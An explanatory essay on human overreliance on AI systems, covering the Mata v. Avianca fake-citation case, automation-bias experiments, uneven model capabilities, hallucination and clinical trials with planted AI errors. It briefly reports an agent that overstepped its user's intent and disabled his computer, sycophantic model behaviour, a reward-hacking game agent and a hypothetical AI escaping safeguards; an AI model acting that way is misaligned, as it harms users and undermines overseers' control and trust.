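# Overreliance on AI systems: how it causes incidents, and whether those incidents serve as warnings

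## What overreliance and warning shots are

Overreliance on an AI system means accepting wrong output from it or giving it a task it cannot do reliably. People who overrely usually mean no harm. They misjudge what the system can do, nobody checks the result properly, and someone acts on it. If this causes harm, the event is an AI incident. It is also a warning shot if the harm is limited but makes a larger future danger credible enough to prompt action.

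### Mata v. Avianca

In March 2023 two New York lawyers, Steven Schwartz and Peter LoDuca, filed a court paper that relied on judicial decisions that did not exist. Castel (2023), the federal judge who later fined them, explained how this happened in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. Their client, Roberto Mata, had sued the airline Avianca because a serving cart hit his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty governing the claim. Schwartz, who did the work, had practised only in state courts, and his firm's research service gave limited access to federal cases. He had never used ChatGPT, but he had heard about it from press reports and his family and thought it was "like a super search engine".

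His first prompt told ChatGPT to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit for filing the claim. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and the chatbot made them up. False content that a language model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. LoDuca signed the paper after reading it for flow and grammar.

Several checks could have ended the matter at that point. Avianca's lawyers wrote on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases. Schwartz looked for one of them, *Varghese*, and could not find it either. He testified that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to access. At some point he also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and the reply was yes. Verification means checking an output against a source independent of the system that produced it. Schwartz's search was verification and its result was correct, but he explained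 it away. His question to ChatGPT was not an independent check. Psychologists call the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence automation bias. It may not fully explain Schwartz's conduct, because Castel did not accept that he stayed innocent for as long as he claimed.

The order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, dated 22 June 2023, imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. It also required them to send letters to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. Judge Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, but he faulted the lawyers for abandoning their duty to make sure their filings were accurate.

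### Reliance and trust

Researchers treat overreliance as a behavior. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) describes it as relying on a language model beyond its warranted capabilities. The paper distinguishes overreliance from trust, the attitude of being willing to be vulnerable because one expects good things of someone or something. Trust makes reliance more likely, and *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) suggested that both overreliance and underreliance may depend on such attitudes. But people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it.

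LoDuca is a good example of the gap. He signed his name to material that ChatGPT had invented, but nothing in the findings suggests that he had any opinion of ChatGPT. A survey of attitudes to chatbots would not have detected his reliance on one. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than twenty-five years, and there is no sign that he asked how Schwartz had done the research.

Whether reliance is excessive depends on the system's reliable competence, meaning the range of tasks it completes correctly as often as the stakes require. An error rate that is harmless in a brainstorming session can be ruinous in a court filing. A system can fall short even when some of its output is correct. Schwartz said he had found two of ChatGPT's cases in his firm's ordinary database, so the output mixed real decisions with invented ones.

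The opposite failure is underreliance, which means rejecting or not using a system when it would have given a better result. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute it to overconfidence in one's own ability, bad experiences with past errors, and discomfort with automation. A lawyer who stopped using all research software after reading about the Mata case would be underrelying.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

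In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into four categories. *Use* is an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation, commonly after too many false alarms. They noted that designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition it detects is. When the condition is rare, even a fairly accurate alarm will mostly be false. *Abuse* is designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the people who must work with it, so that the operator is left with whatever the machine does not do. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues noted that research had found operators often relying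 on automated aids too little as well as too much.

None of Parasuraman and Riley's four terms implies malice, although current writing on AI often uses "misuse" to mean a deliberate attack. A manager who "abuses" automation in their sense may believe he is helping.

Overreliance can produce two kinds of error, which Skitka defined and measured in *Automation*, a report for NASA that predates language models. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. A commission error happens when people follow the aid's directive without checking other information, or despite information that contradicts it. Skitka gave 80 students a simulated flying task, half of them with a monitoring aid. Those students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and students using it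 missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these recommendations an average of 3.92 times, and only one student never did.

The students with the aid did better overall than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82 percent of its directives were correct when 94 percent were. So they overrelied on it even though they trusted it less than its accuracy warranted. This suggests that overreliance isn't just a matter of too much trust, although students doing a low-stakes computer task don't represent pilots or lawyers well.

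Ibrahim and colleagues report that researchers often describe overreliance as errors of commission. Citing an invented case is one such error. This description leaves out errors of omission. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, concluded that automation bias leads to both kinds of error when decision aids are imperfect. A driver who stops watching the road because the car has sounded no alarm makes an error of omission. He has accepted no false statement, but he is relying on the car to watch the road, which it cannot do dependably.

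### Unintended misuse and its neighbours

Unintended misuse occurs when someone who means no harm uses a system for a task it cannot do reliably. In malicious misuse, by contrast, the user intends the harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write phishing emails. Unintended misuse also excludes malfunctions that no user could have caught, and cases where an AI agent (a system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands) goes beyond what its user asked for. Real incidents do not always fit neatly into one of these categories.

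Schwartz's original mistake looks like unintended misuse, but within weeks it had turned into deception about the same fake cases. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and false statements to the court. LoDuca falsely told the court that he was on vacation. In April, under orders to produce the decisions, the lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. Castel remarked that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the mistake soon after Avianca's reply, or after those orders.

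Malfunctions are just as hard to separate from overreliance. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial. Users could hardly have diagnosed the cause. The British Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, was ordinary software, not AI, but it shows how trusting a malfunctioning system becomes overreliance once somebody has grounds for doubt. Horizon miscalculated, and between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office wrongly prosecuted more than 700 people who ran its branches. According to TechTarget's *What is automation bias*, it did so despite contradictory evidence and internal warnings about the software.

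When an agent is involved in an incident, it can be hard to say whether the cause was the user's overreliance or the agent's failure. Ezell and colleagues cite a case from 2024 in which a user gave an agent remote access to his computer, and the agent made changes he had not intended, which left the computer unusable. The agent overstepped, but the user had granted the access, and Ezell and colleagues list excessive access to tools among the conditions that lead to incidents. They describe such an event as the end of a chain of causes in the system's design, the circumstances of its use and the agent's own errors, and they advise analysts to choose the category that helps them find a remedy. That seems sensible for all these borderline cases. Analysts who call the event overreliance will look for tighter permissions and closer supervision, while those who call it an agent failure will look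 for a better agent, though both remedies may be needed.

### Incidents and hazards

The most widely cited definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. As Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, put it, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

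- injury or other harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near miss. "Use" includes intentional and unintentional misuse, as well as use outside a system's intended purpose, so the definition covers overreliance.

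The Mata filing qualifies as an incident, though a modest one, because Avianca had to spend money exposing the fake cases and the OECD counts financial harm to an organisation as harm to property. If Schwartz had looked up every citation before filing and thrown the draft away, the chatbot's behaviour would have been the same, but its hallucinations would have been a hazard at most.

Perset and Aranda also define a serious incident, which involves death or comparably grave harm, and an AI disaster, which disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. They allow that many small incidents can add up to a serious one. This matters for overreliance because a single error may do little harm but recur in thousands of offices.

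Other sources define these terms differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July of that year, and its working definition includes both near misses and actual harms. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* separates them. A discarded brief full of invented cases could therefore be an incident in one record and only a hazard in another.

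### Warning shots

Writers disagree about how much harm an event must do to count as a "warning shot" and what it must make people worry about. In the broad sense, a warning shot is any AI-caused event that raises concern. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, comes close to this sense, describing major events that raise more alarm about AI. In the narrower sense, the concern must be about catastrophe. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* describes an AI-caused event that greatly increases concern about existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.

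Some people also require the event itself to be a disaster. The entry *Warning shot* on the Effective Altruism Forum defines the term as a global catastrophe that raises concern about later ones. It calls anything that increases concern, even the publication of a persuasive book, a "warning sign". By that definition, an AI system's attempt to escape its safeguards would not be a warning shot if its operators stopped it in time. AI Impacts adds the term "fire alarm" for something that creates common knowledge that action is due and socially acceptable, and notes that people use all these terms inconsistently.

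AISafety.info credits the first use of "warning shot" in AI safety writing to Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay describes a future in which automated systems sometimes fail blatantly, as when an automated company takes people's money and disappears. People probably solve the small versions of this problem, which prevents medium-sized failures. Meanwhile, automation keeps spreading until society could not recover if many systems failed together. In this scenario, responding successfully to small warnings can remove the larger ones that would have come next.

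Commenters on LessWrong later disagreed about how much impact an incident must have to count as a warning shot. One proposed that it must change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who dismiss existential risk. He doubted that this would happen, because a system able to frighten people on that scale would probably be able to avoid failing. Another replied that COVID-19 would probably not meet that standard for pandemics, and that we should expect many visible AI failures that fall well short of it. In a separate exchange, commenters discussed an AI agent in a boat-racing game that behaved in unintended ways because its reward was badly specified. One side considered this a minor warning shot already. The other had assumed that someone would have to die or millions of dollars be lost, because a warning shot was supposed to get the attention of people who had ignored the evidence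 so far.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that in practice people define a warning shot as whatever event convinces them of the risk. It expects early failures to look amateurish, perhaps even adorable, so a sceptic can always say that the real warning has yet to come. This objection is fair, and it is a reason to define a warning shot by what the event makes credible and what people then do. AISafety.info's example, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, fits that definition well. The accident was not a global catastrophe, but it marked a turning point in how Americans saw nuclear risk.

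It is much less clear that a $5,000 fine over six invented cases fits. The filing raised concern, so it passes the broad test, but the concern was about lawyers and chatbots, and nobody needs a theory of catastrophe to explain it. It remains unclear why incidents of this kind recur when the check that would prevent many of them is often easy and well known, whether they warn of anything larger, and what courts, regulators and firms change after them.

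## Why people misjudge what an AI system can do dependably

Steven Schwartz had never used ChatGPT before the Mata case, so he had almost no basis for judging what it could do. But experience helps less than one might expect, because people who have watched an AI system do one task well tend to assume it can do similar tasks. That assumption is less safe with an AI system than with a colleague. An AI system may also fail at a task it has done correctly before, and the wording of its answer often doesn't show that it has failed.

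### Uneven ability

Someone who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly do elementary arithmetic. Human skills tend to go together, so an employer can learn a lot about a job applicant from a few samples of work. Language models' abilities go together in different ways. A model may summarise a long document well and then miscount the letters in a common word. Researchers call this pattern a jagged frontier, meaning that the boundary between what a system can and cannot do runs through groups of tasks that look equally hard to a person.

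*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls it a fallacy of composition when people see an AI system perform well on a narrow task and infer that it is competent at tasks that need quite different abilities. Chatbots make this mistake easy because the same text box accepts requests for poems, tax advice and computer code. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this versatility can create an "illusion of universal competence".

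*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI failures as local and hard to predict. A small change in the phrasing, formatting or length of the input can turn a success into a failure. A model can therefore do very well on average and still be hard to use, because a user needs to know how it will do on the task at hand.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). The experiment tested an old model, the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023, and the researchers released their first results that September. Each consultant first did a task without AI to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and brief training in writing prompts. Good work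 could count towards the consultants' bonuses.

About half of the consultants developed a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work. Graders gave the consultants without AI an average of 4.38 out of 10 for quality. Those with only GPT-4 averaged 5.68, and those who also had the training averaged 5.86. The consultants with AI completed 12.2 percent more tasks and worked about 25 percent faster.

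The other half had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed those details, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). Without AI, 84.5 percent of consultants recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6 percent with GPT-4 and 60 percent with GPT-4 and the training. The training may have made the consultants' answers worse, though the evidence for a difference between the two AI groups is weak.

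The errors were hard to detect from the finished work. Graders who did not know the right answer scored each recommendation for coherence and persuasiveness. In the group without AI, correct recommendations scored only about 0.6 points higher than incorrect ones. Among consultants who got the answer wrong, using GPT-4 raised the score by roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points. So a well-argued recommendation was a better sign that the consultant had used AI than that the consultant was right.

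The experiment cannot show how often professionals run into such tasks. It included only one, the brand case, which BCG picked because GPT-4 got it wrong. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* that finding it "wasn't easy". The experiment does show that skilled people with a financial incentive, doing familiar work, could follow a model to a wrong answer that most of their colleagues working without it avoided.

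*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review, concludes that the best systems have passed expert human baselines on a broad range of well-specified tasks. It also finds that AI capabilities remain uneven, and it lists reliability over long tasks among the advantages people still have. Because newer models can do much more, what a user learned from experience with last year's model may not hold for this year's.

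### Generalising from a few answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form expectations about what a language model can do. Respondents estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in standard AI tests. For most random pairs of questions, respondents did not revise their estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs for which they expected respondents to do so.

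Vafa and colleagues use a simple example to show why a more capable model can do worse in practice. One model can do only arithmetic, while a second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. After a few tries, a user may correctly conclude that the first model is good only for arithmetic and use it only for that. The same user may see the second model solve a hard calculus problem and give it all their mathematics. If the three kinds of question come up equally often, the second model gets a third of its work wrong, while the first makes no mistakes on the arithmetic it is given.

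To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers asked eight of them questions and compared the results with what people would have expected. The score they used depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, it makes sense to use a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm, the user should be at least 99 percent sure the model will be right before using it. In general, if a wrong answer does *α* times as much harm as a right one does good, the minimum probability of a right answer is *α*/(1 + *α*).

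When all errors counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 against 0.466 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. At the 99 percent threshold, where mistakes count much more, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca came first with 0.392. The score then depends mostly on whether people foresee a model's failures, and GPT-4's good answers led them to expect too much of it. In one example of such a failure, Llama-2, another model in the test, couldn't keep track of the players' positions in a puzzle about a football match, though it did so in another puzzle with almost the same wording.

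The reversal is interesting, but I would not lean on its size, which is only 0.013 points.

The researchers also estimated people's expectations with a small language model trained on the survey, and each respondent had seen only one answer before generalising from it. The models tested are now several generations old, so the study is better evidence that impressive answers can mislead people than of how much they do so now.

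In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied what people learn from a system's mistakes. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

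Bids fell as failures increased, averaging 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. The researchers had expected failures on easy tasks to discourage people more, because such failures make a tool harder to predict.

The bids also varied less than the failure rates did. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants were cautious about a tool that rarely failed, and only slightly more cautious about one that failed half the time. Some of that caution may reflect doubts about their own ability to write the description required in the second part.

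People may also predict what a system will do from what they would do themselves. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory experiment, participants predicted the choices that GPT-4o would make on a person's behalf, and on average they overestimated how closely those choices would resemble human ones. This is hard to reconcile with the diagram experiment, since people who expect a machine to be like a person should find its failures on easy tasks especially alarming. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the key factor is how clearly users can see the pattern of failures. People accept that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but cannot hold a conversation, because they know its limits. Participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues watched a tool do one kind of task and then saw a summary of its results, but chatbot users rarely get such clear information.

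### The gap between sometimes and dependably

A user may know that a system can do a task but not how often it will succeed. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, publishes one of the few measures that show this difference. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long human experts need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that length of time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is the length at which it is 80 percent.

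Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that its 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes. Requiring the model to succeed four times in five, instead of one in two, therefore shortened the horizon by a factor of almost eleven.

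These numbers are rough. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gave the longer figure a 95 percent confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. A week later, METR (2026) published estimates from a larger set of tasks that put the model's 50 percent horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in that set had measured human times, and the rest had estimated ones. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

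Another weakness of the 80 percent figure is that METR fits a single curve with two parameters, which cannot follow a model's results on easy and hard tasks separately. A model that improves on very hard tasks can therefore get a shorter 80 percent horizon, even if it has become no worse at anything. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon, which it estimates would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, almost none of them faulty. Even a perfect model fails a faulty task, so a test with 2 percent faulty tasks could never show 99 percent success.

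Yet many users need a success rate closer to 99 percent. METR cautions that people cannot necessarily delegate tasks as long as a model's 50 percent horizon. Some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more, particularly where reliability is critical and the result is hard to check. The horizon also varies with the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks.

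A system with a 50 percent success rate can still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user whose first few tasks come from the first third will see no failures, while retrying a task from the second third won't help. Users don't learn much about the next task by repeating the last one.

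Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If a system gets each step right 99 percent of the time, its chance of completing a 20-step task without an error is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82 percent. At 95 percent per step, the chance falls to 36 percent.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |

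To finish a 20-step task correctly 99 times in 100, a system can make no more than about one error in every 2,000 steps. A user who checks a few steps and finds them all correct could easily miss an error rate high enough to make most long tasks fail.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Real errors often cluster, as GPT-5's results suggest, and a system whose errors all fall in the same few tasks will complete more tasks than the table shows. A check that catches and fixes four out of five errors would also raise the success rate per step from 95 to 99 percent, and the chance of completing 20 steps from 36 to 82 percent. But the check must be able to recognise errors, and a system's own confidence is a poor guide to where they are.

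### Why models sound sure when they are wrong

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues mathematically that the way developers train language models would cause hallucinations even if the training text contained no errors. A model can learn spelling from patterns in its training text, but no pattern connects a person's name to their birthday, so a model that has not learned the date itself cannot tell which of many plausible dates is right. The argument also covers models that reason at length or search for documents, so these features do not remove the problem in principle. The paper also reports that when three popular chatbots were asked for the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation, none gave the correct title or year.

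*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) points out that tests which count only correct answers favour guessing over admitting ignorance. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with a 10 percent chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. A developer who keeps whichever version scores highest will tend to keep the one that guesses. If a wrong answer lost nine points instead, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 90 percent likely to be right.

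The same paper tested how models respond when a question leaves out information needed to answer it. It put 142 factual questions to several models in two forms, one complete and one that left unclear who or what the question was about. Two raters scored 5,620 responses. When the models attempted an answer, they were wrong 39.1 percent of the time on the complete questions and 52.0 percent on the unclear ones. Every model did worse on specialist questions than on general ones. The models either asked for clarification or answered as if nothing were missing, and the wording of their answers did not reveal when they were guessing.

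Those error rates depend heavily on which questions were chosen, so they are a poor guide to how often chatbots are wrong in everyday use. The comparison between the two forms of each question is more informative, because both had the same correct answer. It shows that a user who asks a vague question can get a worse answer that sounds no less confident.

Models also misjudge their own chances of success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether language models could predict their success at a task before trying it. Every model was overconfident, although most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, with Anthropic's Claude models a partial exception. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked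 through tasks with many steps, which is a reason to doubt that an agent will notice its own mistake halfway through a long task. Only some models became less overconfident after failures.

The style of the output adds to the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues note that models imitate experts through citations, structured answers and assertive phrasing, and that users may mistake this polish for reliability. The mistake is understandable, because a person usually needs some knowledge to write a well-organised answer with references. A language model can produce these features even when the content is false, as it did with the invented cases in the Mata filing.

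Models can also be sycophantic, agreeing with users or flattering them too readily. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) found that people expect different responses from an AI system than from another person, even to the same question. Its hypothesis is that they expect more objective information from AI. But the models' assumptions about their users matched what people want from other people. A user may therefore ask for an assessment, receive reassurance, and take it as an impartial judgment. The paper cites other research in which sycophantic AI had a worse influence on people who saw AI as more objective.

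### Names, descriptions and test scores

Many people form expectations of an AI system before they use it, based on what others call it and say about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, argues that the language we use for AI systems encourages us to see human qualities in them, and that decades of science fiction reinforce the habit. It recommends describing systems by their specific capacities. Words like "reasoning" are especially risky because they name both a general human ability and a product feature. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* suggests that showing users a model's written chain of reasoning could make them more confident in the answer and more willing to defer to it.

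Labels can affect behaviour as well as attitudes. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's reliance on an algorithm depended on whether it was described as a novice or an expert. Marketing claims and product names, including those of driver-assistance systems, may well have a similar effect, but we cannot infer its size for any particular product from research on labels.

Test scores can mislead people in similar ways to marketing, even though they look more objective. The Decoder's headline about Claude Opus 4.5 was accurate because it said "some tasks", and the article also gave the 27-minute figure. But a reader who remembers only "nearly five hours" could still conclude that the model can work unsupervised for an afternoon. METR says its horizon does not measure how long an agent can work on its own. Its tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions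 and success criteria that a computer can check. In follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

More fundamentally, a benchmark has a fixed set of questions, while users choose their own tasks, partly based on the scores. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a business owner who wants a language model to answer emails from clients. No standard test covers her clients or her business, and building one for them would be impractical. She will probably try the model on a few emails, like the replies, and let it answer the rest.

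## Why people fail to catch the errors

The business owner may intend to read each reply before it goes out. If the first hundred are fine, she will probably read the next hundred less carefully, and she could miss one that promises a client a refund she does not offer. People who know that a system makes mistakes can still miss them because their attention fades, they explain away evidence against the system, or checking can take more effort than it seems to be worth.

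### How attention lapses

Someone who supervises a fairly reliable system may start by checking its output against another source. The checks keep confirming the output, so they come to feel like wasted effort, especially if she has other work to do. She then checks less often or less thoroughly, which psychologists call complacency. Her vigilance, or readiness to notice something rare, declines too. When the system misses a problem, she is unlikely to be looking for it herself, so she makes an error of omission by failing to act on it.

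A user who gets a wrong recommendation may follow it without consulting another source. She may also consult one and decide that the system must know better, much as Schwartz explained away his failed search for *Varghese*. Or she may look straight at the contradictory information without taking it in. This last failure is hard to guard against, because she will sincerely report that she checked. Mosier, Skitka and Heers saw something similar when they had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly scenarios that gave them opportunities to make automation errors. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember expected cues that had not been there.

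In the flying experiment that Skitka reported to NASA, students with a monitoring aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without one. The attention they saved brought no obvious benefit. They were no better at their main task, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, than students without the aid, and they found the work no easier.

Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated such results as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits, which goes further than the experiment supports. On the 88 events where the aid was right, students with it responded correctly to an average of 83, compared with 72 for students without it. Taking the aid away would have caused more errors than it prevented, at least if every event mattered equally.

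Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested two obvious remedies, adding a second person and warning people about the problem. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had not announced (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong directives (errors of commission). Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. One possible reason is that a trained person can compare a directive with the instruments, but has nothing to compare when the automation is silent. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about causes, and that it encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every reason that people miss errors.

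### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical researchers can plant errors in an AI system's advice and count how many doctors follow them. In an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the product did not exist. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first 10 suggestions were correct, to give the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

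Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists the figures were 81.3 and 24.8 percent, and for very experienced ones 82.3 and 45.5 percent. None of these figures measures how the radiologists would have done alone, so some of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping them. Users would also probably soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong on 30 percent of mammograms.

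*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience offered more protection. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers judged 63.3 percent of these scans normal without AI but only 23.3 percent with it. Very experienced readers judged 63.3 percent normal both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, too few to conclude that experts are immune.

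Language models give advice in fluent prose, which users can request or ignore. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of such advice, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary medical resources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial's plan, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), dates from the month before the trial began.

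Physicians whose recommendations contained no planted errors averaged 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* notes that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger still.

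The trial is good evidence that training does not protect doctors from bad advice. But it had no group working without ChatGPT, so its results can't distinguish doctors who abandoned a correct diagnosis from those who never had one and missed out on correct advice. It was also small, and half the advice given to one group was wrong.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) comes closer to isolating abandoned judgments, because it recorded what pathology experts thought before they saw the AI's advice. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image, and each estimate was classed as above or below 25 percent. In 560 assessments with AI, the experts usually stood by their first judgment, but they switched to the AI's side of the 25 percent line 67 times. They gave up a correct judgment in 38 of these cases, or about 7 percent of all assessments, and corrected a mistake in the other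 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more common, but the estimates that resulted from them under time pressure were further from the truth.

### When checking seems worth the cost

Even an attentive person would not check everything. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people have limited time and mental capacity, and may accept a model's output without checking it when a task demands more than they can give. They also describe models of human reliance in which people weigh how likely the system is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake.

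A simpler model is enough to explain many missing checks. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *L* the loss that the user will bear if a wrong output goes through, and *c* the cost of checking. If a check always catches the error, it pays the user to check when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an output has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, and checking it takes $30 worth of the user's time. An error would cost the user $1,000 and everyone affected, including the user, a total of $10,000. Checking saves the user an average of $20, which is less than it costs, but saves everyone together an average of $200. A user can therefore skip the check without being lazy or biased, even though society would be better off if the user checked.

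With these losses, the user gains from checking only when the chance of error is above 3 percent, while society gains when it is above 0.3 percent. Between those figures, users have a reason to skip checks that other people need. A check that catches only half of the errors widens this range for the user, because it isn't worth his $30 until the chance of error exceeds 6 percent.

Each term can separately lead a user not to check. Users act on the *p* they believe in, which may be far too low for the reasons given in the last section. The effort of checking, *c*, is small for a lawyer looking up a case in a database and large for a doctor redoing a diagnosis from scratch. Much of the loss, *L*, often falls on a client, a patient or a stranger, though court sanctions against lawyers who cite invented cases move some of it back to the person who could have checked. A legal duty of human oversight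 may do the same, but it does not make checking easier. Cues that show people which outputs to doubt can make it easier. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, such cues raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points.

Raising the stakes may not reduce errors if people don't feel that the stakes are higher. When Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots more accountable for their performance, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and feeling accountable may not have been the cause, since conscientious pilots might both feel more accountable and check more.

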